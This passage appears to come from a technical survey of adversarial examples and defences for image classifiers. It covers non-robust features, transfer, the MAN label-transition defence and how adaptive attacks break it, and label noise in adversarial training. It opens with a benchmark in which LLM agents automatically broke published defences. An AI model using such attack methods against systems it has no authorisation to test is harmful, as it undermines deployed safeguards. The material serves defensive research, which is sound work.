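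The benchmark began with a search of more than 600,000 papers, which yielded 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrote published ideas as short, clean exercises.

In the version presented at the ICML conference, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as textbook-style exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but they broke 13% and 30% of the research code defences. Since the exercises implement the same kinds of defence, much of the extra difficulty probably came from untidy,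 poorly documented code, which offers no protection against a patient human attacker.

These results are for models available by mid-2025 and are a lower bound on what later agents can do. They weaken the claim that adaptive testing always needs a human expert, since agents handled more than a third of the real cases. However, a successful attack in the benchmark does not conclusively refute the defence because, according to the draft, some of its implementations may use simplified versions or poor settings. A better-tuned version might resist attack for longer.

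## Does adversarial noise contain patterns that can be learned?

A defender can model adversarial noise only if the noise has some regularity. If each perturbation exploited a separate quirk of one trained network, studying old perturbations would not help defend against new ones. Zhou and colleagues, who learn how noise flips labels, hold that the noise contains features that generalise. They cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), whose main experiment trained a classifier on images that all appear to have the wrong label.

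### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

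A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the second quantity below zero.

A feature can predict an image's class well and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Suppose, as a made-up example, that images in class $+1$ are brighter by 0.01 in each of their 3,072 numbers and images in class $-1$ are darker by 0.01, while every number also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see the difference, but the average over the whole image has a standard deviation of only 0.0018 around its class value, so its sign almost always gives the right class. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can lower every number by 0.031, which moves the average of a bright image from 0.01 to −0.021 and reverses the feature. If the classes were brighter and darker by 0.2, the same attack would leave the average at 0.169, and the feature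 would be robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds artificial test data on the same pattern, with strong robust features and a larger number of weak non-robust ones.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues claim that classifiers therefore come to rely on non-robust features, and that attacks work by reversing them. If they are right, the noise that makes a classifier mistake a dog for a frog contains faint patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

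### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog").
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier answer with the target, changing the image by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$.
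4. Replace the image's true label with the target.
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unmodified test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The classifier trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on the real test set with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets. Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

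The random-target set's labels were drawn at random, so the unmodified images carry no information about them, and whatever the new classifier learned came from the noise. The fixed-target set is a harder test because the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, but by a rule that is wrong for the test images. A classifier that followed that rule would label every test dog a frog and score close to zero.

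A converse experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them normally. The new network was 21.9% accurate under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5, while a network trained on the original images was 0% accurate. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Their network was 42.2% accurate at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained original, so rebuilding the data this way is a poor substitute for adversarial training. They found that the new network used non-robust features, probably because the "robust" images still contained them.

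### Two other explanations

The journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019, and two offered other reasons why networks could learn from the relabelled images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that robust features had leaked into the noise. For example, a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs is robust if an attack can shift it by only 0.1, because the attack can't reverse it. Random relabelling reduces the feature's correlation with the label to zero, but an attack towards "cat" raises the feature by 0.1, which creates a weak correlation that a network can learn.

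Goh measured the leak using ten provably robust features. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target set and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set. So some of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-target set comes from robust features, and perhaps more than this simple classifier can detect. He found no leak in the fixed-target set, so the 43.7% accuracy from that set is better evidence for non-robust features.

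Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images without any adversarial noise. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace concluded that the new network had acquired the first network's knowledge through the labels, a process called distillation, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation.

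In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that their result also holds when the second network has a different architecture, so useful features must be passing between the networks, as they had claimed. Wallace's experiment also differed from theirs because its wrong labels had causes in the pictures. For example, a network may call a horse a frog because the background is green. A randomly chosen target has no such link to the picture, so the noise has to supply it.

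### Transfer between models

Szegedy and co-workers found that noise computed against one network often fools others. Two networks trained from different random starting points are unlikely to share accidental flaws, so this transfer is evidence that the noise exploits something common to both. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed ordinary PGD noise against one CIFAR-10 network and applied it to a freshly trained network of the same design. The second network gave the attacker's chosen label for 52.1% of the images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and for 82.5% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5.

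Ilyas and colleagues linked transfer to learnable features more directly. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if shared non-robust features cause both the learning and the transfer.

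Networks share these patterns only to a limited extent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, both extracted from networks trained with labels. They then trained other networks on these images using one method with labels and three without, which were matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing random noise. To score each set, they measured the accuracy a simple classifier could reach using what the network had learned, and divided it by the accuracy after training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. The patterns therefore depend partly on learning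 from labels. A defender can still use them, because the defender's classifier usually learns from labels too.

### Noise with nothing to learn

Nakkiran then made noise that does not transfer. He trained ten further networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ and changed the attack's objective. To push an image of class $y$ towards the target $t$, his attack minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

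The first term makes the attacked network $f$ output $t$, while the second keeps the other ten networks classifying the image correctly. At 8/255, this attack still succeeded on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD, but the transfer rate to a new network dropped from 52.1% to 0.8%.

When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with this noise and fixed targets, the new classifier reached only 2.5% accuracy on the real test set, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD noise in the same $\ell_\infty$ setting. It had learned the visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of test images the shifted label. Even with ordinary PGD noise, his classifier followed the visible content more often (40.4%) than the noise (23.7%). Engstrom and colleagues say their classifiers relied more on the non-robust features, and Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ results agree, so which of the two a classifier relies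 on more depends on the attack.

He also built a task in which the data have no weak direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, so a defender could not find it by searching the data.

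Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that fixing a network's flaws will not be enough while useful non-robust features exist, not that all adversarial noise uses real features. This leaves open how often the noise uses real features and how often it exploits a network's flaws.

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured how often adversarial noise appears to be specific to the attacked network. They first confirmed the earlier experiments, getting 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones, and 11.3% and 7.8% with noise made by Nakkiran's method. They then trained four copies of each attacked network from different random starts, measured how far successful noise shifted the copies' average output, and compared this shift with the usual difference between real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on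 CIFAR-10 for which the shift was less than a tenth of that difference. A shift this small suggests that the noise is specific to the attacked network.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, nearly all successful noise against an ordinary network also affects its copies, but more than a third of the successful noise against an adversarially trained network hardly affects that network's copies. The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds of noise as ends of a continuous range. The 0.2% also describes only the noise that PGD finds. At the same budget, Nakkiran's attack almost always succeeded with noise that did not transfer.

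Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes affect the two kinds of noise differently. After these transformations, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring examples went back to the true label. The transformations may work less well against network-specific noise from an adaptive attacker, who would average over them, because the attacks in this test ignored them.

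### Tests on other images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). Classifiers trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. They reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. All the targets were random, so Goh's leak probably accounts for part of the accuracy.

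Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) provide an indirect test in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. To stop attackers reconstructing the training photographs, they reversed the step used in adversarial training, pushing face-recognition networks towards non-robust features. This defence worked better than earlier ones and preserved more accuracy. It also made the networks easier to fool with adversarial noise, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts.

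A pattern can be useful across many images and still depend on the image around it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unmodified ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. These made up 4.3–5.0% of the images for most of the network pairs they compared. Removing the finest detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of them. But when the researchers transplanted that detail onto other photographs, those photographs received the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time, little more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. Both networks classified the original versions of the receiving photographs correctly, so their labels were hard to change, and none of the transplanted detail came from an attacker. Still, the result counts against a noise model that uses one fixed pattern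 per class, and in favour of one that takes each image into account.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a different observation: classifiers also make mistakes when the noise is random. Suppose that the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from an image. Add Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the image's $n$ numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the value of $n$. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that it exceeds $d$:

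$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $t$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If random noise with $\sigma=0.1$ produces an error rate of 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.326$. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}=0.1\times388\approx39$. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about 167 times shorter than random noise that causes an error only 1 time in 100. For a CIFAR-10 image with the same $\sigma$ and error rate, the boundary is at the same distance, but the typical noise length is only 5.5, so the ratio is 24. This is the earlier linear calculation with a measured error rate in place of known weights.

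Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they estimated the $\sigma$ that produces a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was a clear exception, because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in random noise.

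A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier's error rate $\mu$ under this noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy of the image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. With the numbers above, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem gives no guarantee for the clean image.

Ford and colleagues explain how close the errors are to clean inputs. Ilyas and colleagues propose a compatible explanation for why the decision boundary lies there. They point out that the noise argument doesn't explain why networks make errors in random noise at all, and suggest that random noise disrupts non-robust features most.

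Defenders can also use this link to check a defence quickly, by measuring whether it improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and a network trained to remove adversarial noise. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that moves the boundary away should usually improve it, though the digit network shows that failing this check does not prove a defence worthless.

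### From a pattern to a defence

A noise model can learn regularities that standard attacks share across architectures and random starts. But it cannot treat the noise as fixed because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the noise depends on the data, the attack and the target network. The relabelling experiment used noise computed against one trained, undefended network, so the attack was oblivious.

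Even against that attack, the pattern indicates the wrong label. Under the fixed rule, a defender who recognised frog patterns in a picture of something else could infer that the picture showed a dog. With random targets, recognising those patterns only rules out "frog" and leaves nine classes, so the defender still has to recover the true class from the visible content.

Removing the patterns also reduces accuracy on clean images, where they are useful. On the tissue slides, Mouton and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 88.6%, while their adversarially trained one, which relies less on non-robust features, scored 76.1%. It may also be impossible to separate non-robust features from robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so a filter that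 deleted them would damage evidence for the true class.

The main difficulty is that an attacker can avoid whatever patterns the defender has learned. Nakkiran's attack added one term to keep its noise from fooling ten other networks, and its success rate fell by only one percentage point. An attacker who knows the defence can replace those networks with the noise model and search for noise that the model gets wrong. Crawford and colleagues' table suggests that such noise is plentiful, since noise specific to the attacked network was much more common at 8/255 after adversarial training than before.

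## Can a classifier learn how attacks flip its labels?

Zhou and colleagues presented their defence, Modeling Adversarial Noise (MAN), at the ICML conference in 2022. MAN pairs a classifier with a second network, which takes the same image and estimates what the true label probably is for each label the classifier might give. They chose to correct labels rather than rebuild images partly because any noise left in a rebuilt image can grow as it passes through the classifier's later layers.

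### Correcting a label with a matrix

Entry $T_{ij}(x')$ of the label transition matrix is the probability that the true label $Y$ is $j$ if the classifier gives the input $x'$ the label $Y'=i$. Each row sums to 1. Weighting the rows by the classifier's own probabilities gives the corrected ones:

$$P(Y\mid x')=T(x')^{\top}P(Y'\mid x').$$

Suppose there are three classes, and an attacker has altered an image of class 1 so that the classifier prefers class 2:

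$$P(Y')=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.7\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.8&0.15&0.05\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected probability of class 1 is $0.2\times0.9+0.7\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.75$. Classes 2 and 3 get 0.125 each, so the label returns to class 1. Most of the correction comes from the 0.8 in the second row, which is the probability that this image belongs to class 1 if the classifier labels it class 2.

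Using one fixed matrix for all images could introduce errors. An unattacked image of class 2 might produce the same probabilities, and the matrix above would move it to class 1. MAN therefore uses a transition network, a ResNet-18 in the main experiments, to compute a new matrix for each input. This network has to detect flipped labels from the pixels, so its task is close to classification itself. In the extreme case where all the rows of $T$ are equal, the corrected probabilities would not depend on the classifier's output, and the transition network would be a second classifier that had learned nothing about flips.

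The matrix is also small only when there are few classes. Tiny-ImageNet, the other dataset in the tests, has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. A full matrix for it has 40,000 entries, more than three times the 12,288 numbers in each image. Zhou and colleagues leave learning the matrix well for many classes to future work.

### The matrix for mislabelled data

MAN borrows the transition matrix from research on training data that people have mislabelled. In that research, the matrix runs in the opposite direction, from clean labels to noisy ones. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) gives the usual definition, the probability that an image whose clean label is $k$ receives the noisy label $j$. Recovering the clean labels requires inverting this matrix.

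For example, suppose annotators label 20% of class 1 images as class 2, and 10% of class 2 images as class 1. A model trained on their labels gives an image a 0.45 probability of class 1. The true probability $p$ then satisfies $0.8p+0.1(1-p)=0.45$, so $p=0.5$. But if the model's estimate were 0.05, $p$ would be about −0.07, which is not a valid probability. MAN's matrix maps the given label to the true one, so it needs no inversion and always returns valid probabilities.

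MAN's matrix is also easier to learn than one for mislabelled data, because MAN's trainer creates the attacks and knows every true label. Researchers with mislabelled data do not know which labels are wrong, so they must estimate the matrix indirectly.

However, a matrix of this kind depends on how common attacks are. MAN trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Suppose that in this mixture, an image labelled 2 has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) of being a class 1 image whose label an attack flipped. If attackers had altered only 1% of the images, the odds would be 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance. A system that is rarely attacked would therefore correct too many labels where the pixels provide only weak evidence.

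### Training the two networks together

Let $\omega$ be the weights of the transition network and $\theta$ those of the classifier. A batch of $n$ clean images and their $n$ attacked versions gives $2n$ triplets $(x'_i,y'_i,y_i)$. The given label $y'_i$ is the true label for a clean image and the label the attack produced for an attacked one. Since $y'_i$ is a single class, it picks out one row of the matrix, and the transition network's loss is

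$$\mathcal L_T(\omega)=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\log T_{y'_i,\,y_i}(x'_i;\omega).$$

The classifier's loss uses its actual probabilities $p_k$ and measures the error of the corrected answer:

$$\mathcal L_{tar}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\log\sum_k p_k(x'_i;\theta)\,T_{k,\,y_i}(x'_i;\omega).$$

Training repeats these steps.

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.
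3. Combine the clean and attacked images and record their given labels.
4. Compute the classifier's probabilities and the matrix for each image, and multiply them.
5. Update $\omega$ to lower $\mathcal L_T$ and $\theta$ to lower $\mathcal L_{tar}$.

$\mathcal L_{tar}$ can be low even if the classifier's own label is wrong. If the classifier always confused cats with dogs and the matrix always swapped them back, the loss would be as low as if the classifier had been right. Something similar seems to have happened in practice. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the jointly trained pair is 82.72% accurate, but the classifier on its own is only 8.67% accurate, slightly worse than guessing. The matrix must be correcting most labels even when there is no attack, so it is not just a table of the flips that attackers cause.

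### Accuracy under oblivious and adaptive attacks

For the oblivious test, Zhou and colleagues trained only the transition network and left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier unchanged. AutoAttack, aimed at the classifier alone, reduced its accuracy from 88.98% to 0%. With the matrix, accuracy under the same attack was 79.90%. Although the transition network had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ PGD noise, accuracy was about 78% under CW and DDN, two attacks that look for small $\ell_2$ changes. The patterns it had learned also carried over to other architectures. When Zhou and colleagues attached the same transition network to an ordinary VGG-19 and an ordinary Wide-ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.62% and 69.13%.

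For the adaptive test, they trained both networks together and attacked the corrected output. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent with a ResNet-18 classifier. FWA is an attack that exploits spatial structure in the image. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

| Attack | Adversarial training | MAN | TRADES | MAN with TRADES | MART | MAN with MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
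| None (clean images) | 83.39 | 82.72 | 80.70 | 80.34 | 78.21 | 77.83 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 42.38 | 44.83 | 46.29 | 48.65 | 50.23 | 50.95 |
| AutoAttack | 39.01 | 39.43 | 42.71 | 44.40 | 43.96 | 44.42 |
| FWA | 15.44 | 29.53 | 20.54 | 29.13 | 25.56 | 31.23 |
| CW | 0.00 | 43.17 | 0.00 | 1.46 | 0.02 | 1.53 |
| DDN | 0.09 | 10.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Under AutoAttack, MAN gains 0.42 percentage points over plain adversarial training. The standard deviations of the two results are 0.73 and 0.51 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Under PGD, the gain is 2.45 points, from 42.38% to 44.83% (the paper's figure of 5.78% is relative). Most of this gain disappears under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack, so MAN may be making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing many of them.

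MAN helps somewhat more in other settings. With TRADES, the gain under AutoAttack is 1.69 points. With VGG-19 for both networks, accuracy rises from 26.00% to 33.19%. That gain is far too large to be chance, but a ResNet-18 still reaches higher accuracy with plain adversarial training. When the batch size is reduced from 1,024 images to 128, adversarial training reaches 43.55% and MAN reaches 44.67%. The smaller batch alone therefore improved plain adversarial training by 4.5 points, about ten times as much as MAN did at the larger batch size.

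MAN's accuracy under CW is 43.17%, compared with zero for adversarial training. This is probably a failure of the attack, since CW can make larger changes than the training budget allows. DDN has the same aim and reduced accuracy to 10.63%, so harmful changes exist for most of the images on which CW failed. With TRADES or MART training, accuracy under CW falls to about 1.5%. Zhou and colleagues leave the reason for later study. It may be that CW normally compares a network's raw scores, while MAN returns probabilities, which barely respond to small changes in the image when the classifier is very confident. TRADES and MART tend to produce less confident classifiers, which would make harmful changes easier to find, but this explanation is untested.

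### The classifier and the matrix as one function

The main objection to MAN is that an attacker does not have to fool the classifier and then hope that the matrix misses it. The two networks together form one function from pixels to probabilities, $F_j(x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,T_{ij}(x)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x F_j=\sum_i T_{ij}\,\nabla_x p_i+\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x T_{ij}.$$

An attacker who follows this gradient changes the classifier's probabilities and the matrix at the same time, in whatever combination does the most damage. Any robustness has to come from training, because multiplying by a matrix adds no protection by itself.

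Zhou and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their method as standard adversarial training applied to the two networks combined, and they reply that joint training prepares both networks for attacks on the combined output. Joint training did work better than training the transition network alone beside a fixed classifier. But if MAN is adversarial training of an unusual architecture, the main question is whether that architecture is better than a plain one of the same size.

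To test this, they adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks side by side and averaged their scores. This control reached 42.40% under PGD and 39.09% under AutoAttack, almost the same as a single network, so the extra weights do not explain MAN's gains under PGD and FWA. Under AutoAttack, though, MAN beats the control by only 0.34 points. MAN also multiplies its two outputs instead of averaging them, so a closer comparison would keep the multiplication and drop $\mathcal L_T$. That would show whether the record of flipped labels contributes anything.

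The paper includes two other adaptive attacks, both weaker than the direct one. One is designed to turn the matrix into a specific target that reverses the order of the classes, and it leaves accuracy at 70.18%. An attacker doesn't need that matrix, since any wrong label is enough.

The other, called the dual attack, maximises the error of the corrected output plus the error of the classifier's own output. MAN's accuracy is 70.63% under dual PGD and 45.13% under dual AutoAttack, compared with 44.83% and 39.43% under the direct attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for some images the dual attack mainly follows the classifier's gradient, and that the matrix then corrects the resulting label. The attack would follow that gradient because the gradient of cross-entropy is largest when the answer is already wrong, and the classifier's own answer is wrong on more than 90% of clean images. Many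 steps therefore increase the error on labels that are already wrong, which does not help the attacker. The higher accuracy under the dual attack is not evidence of extra robustness, and the best estimate of MAN's accuracy under attack remains 39.43% or less.

MAN also passes the usual checks for gradient masking. Its accuracy is 76.81% against a single PGD step and 67.30% against AutoAttack examples generated on another network, and it falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows.

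After joint training, the transition network does not work well with a different classifier. When Zhou and colleagues moved it to an ordinary VGG-19, accuracy under adaptive AutoAttack fell to 7.36%. The two jointly trained networks had probably adapted to each other's outputs. The transition network cannot have ignored the classifier entirely, because changing the classifier would then have made no difference. Fine-tuning the transition network for the VGG-19 raised accuracy to 30.30%, which is higher than that of an adversarially trained VGG-19 but well below the 39.01% of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Since the transition network is itself a ResNet-18, a defender would do better to train that network adversarially and use it as the classifier.

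### Detecting attacks, and a later version

The matrix can also be used to detect attacks. The diagonal entry $T_{ii}$ is the estimated probability that label $i$ is right when the classifier gives it. Zhou and colleagues treat an image as clean if the entry for the classifier's label is the largest on the diagonal, and as attacked otherwise. In the three-class example, the diagonal is (0.9, 0.15, 0.8) and the classifier's label is 2, so the image counts as attacked, with a score of $1-0.15=0.85$.

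The detector was tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images against PGD and DDN. An attacker who knew about it would need to change the label and evade detection, and so would add a term to the attack's objective to keep the relevant diagonal entry high. The method also relies on a classifier that is usually right on clean images. The jointly trained classifier is usually wrong on them, so using it would probably cause many false alarms.

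The journal version, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples Via Modeling Adversarial Noise* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds a robustness constraint on the matrix, intended to make the transition network harder to attack. The constraint addresses the second sum in the gradient above, the part of an attack that works by changing $T$. Zhou, Wang and colleagues report better accuracy under several attacks and strong detection. But the classifier and matrix still form one function, so the new version needs to be tested against the same direct attacks as the old one.

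### Which wrong labels do attacks produce?

Hou, Han and Li found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* that label flips are predictable to some degree even in untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. Classes that look alike act as "virtual targets" for each other, and attacked images of one tend to be classified as the other.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, counted the flips for each class. Each class had one especially misleading wrong label, and the pattern of flips differed considerably between classes. During training, they use these counts to aim each attack at the wrong label that the image's class is most often flipped to, and they scale the perturbation budget by the share of images flipped to that label. The counts affect only training,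 so unlike MAN's matrix, they do not add a component that an attacker could manipulate at test time.

These regularities describe attacks that produce whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, but an attacker can choose other labels. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020), the attacker draws a target label for each input at random, using a transition matrix optimised to produce a chosen overall mix of labels. On a spoken-command recognition task, the attacks came close to the chosen mix while still fooling the classifier on a high proportion of inputs. Against such attacks, a defender who corrected labels using a fixed table of past flips would be using the wrong table. MAN's dependence on the input helps here only if the noise still contains patterns like those in its training attacks.

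### Wrong labels inside adversarial training

MAN and ordinary adversarial training both assume that an attacked image keeps its original label with certainty. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this assumption puts wrong labels into the training data. If an attack makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, "cat" may still be the best label, but a less certain one.

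Suppose 1,000 nearly identical images are all clearly cats, and after an attack the right probabilities are 90% cat and 10% other classes. Labels drawn from those probabilities would include about 100 that were not "cat". Adversarial training labels all 1,000 as cats, which amounts to an error rate of about 10%. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error rate $p_e$. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows, it is

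$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M,$$

where $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, $L$ limits how steeply that probability changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are limits on its curvature. For small budgets the bound grows with $\varepsilon$, and it is larger when the clean images are ambiguous. Nobody can check the curvature conditions for real photographs, so the experiments are the more convincing part of the case.

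The experiments concern robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. When Dong and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on a fixed set of images attacked with a budget of 16/255, it overfitted noticeably. Training on images with random Gaussian noise did not cause this overfitting, even at a noise size of 80/255. Overfitting in adversarial training also weakened with smaller budgets and with less ambiguous images, as the bound suggests.

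Their remedy replaces the copied label with a mixture of that label and the probabilities from a network that has already been through adversarial training:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y).$$

Here $z$ is the earlier network's scores, and the temperature $\tau$ makes its probabilities less extreme when it is above 1. On CIFAR-10, the method automatically set $\tau=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$. If the earlier network gives an attacked cat image probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the new label is 0.68 cat and 0.24 dog.

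With plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack peaked at 47.35% and fell to 41.42% by the end of training. With the new labels, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, so most of the benefit came from preventing the late decline. This matters for MAN because Zhou and colleagues compare networks at the end of training, not at their peaks. The 5.9-point decline that Dong and colleagues measured is much larger than MAN's gain of 0.42 points, so a small difference in how fast two methods overfit could produce a gain of that size.

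*Soften to Defend* (2024) also links robust overfitting to memorising unreliable labels, and uses the network's own predictions to refine them. *NoiLIn* (2021) deliberately adds wrong labels to improve adversarial training. This seems to conflict with refining labels, but the two approaches are compatible if the trainer redraws the wrong labels at random each time an image comes up, because the average loss then equals the loss for a softened label. With a 10% flip rate, for example, a cat image is in effect labelled 90% cat and 10% other classes.

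Softened labels may help for other reasons, however. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, point to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. On their account, an all-or-nothing label penalises that higher score, so it can teach the network to discard a useful feature even when the label is correct. They found that a network's use of shared features rose until its robustness peaked, at epoch 108 of 200, and then fell. The fall was much smaller when the network was trained on softened labels from another network.

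Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the overfitting to particular images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each, and found that all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at their peak robustness. For a larger network, WRN-34-10, the number was only 1,559, so most of these images are not simply mislabelled. In their theoretical model, a small network learns from the probabilities of a larger, more robust one. If the larger network is confident about images whose robust features the small one cannot represent, the small network memorises accidental noise in them instead. This happens even though the confident labels are correct, which suggests that wrong labels are not the only cause of robust overfitting.

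## Can attacks be described by a learned set or probability distribution?

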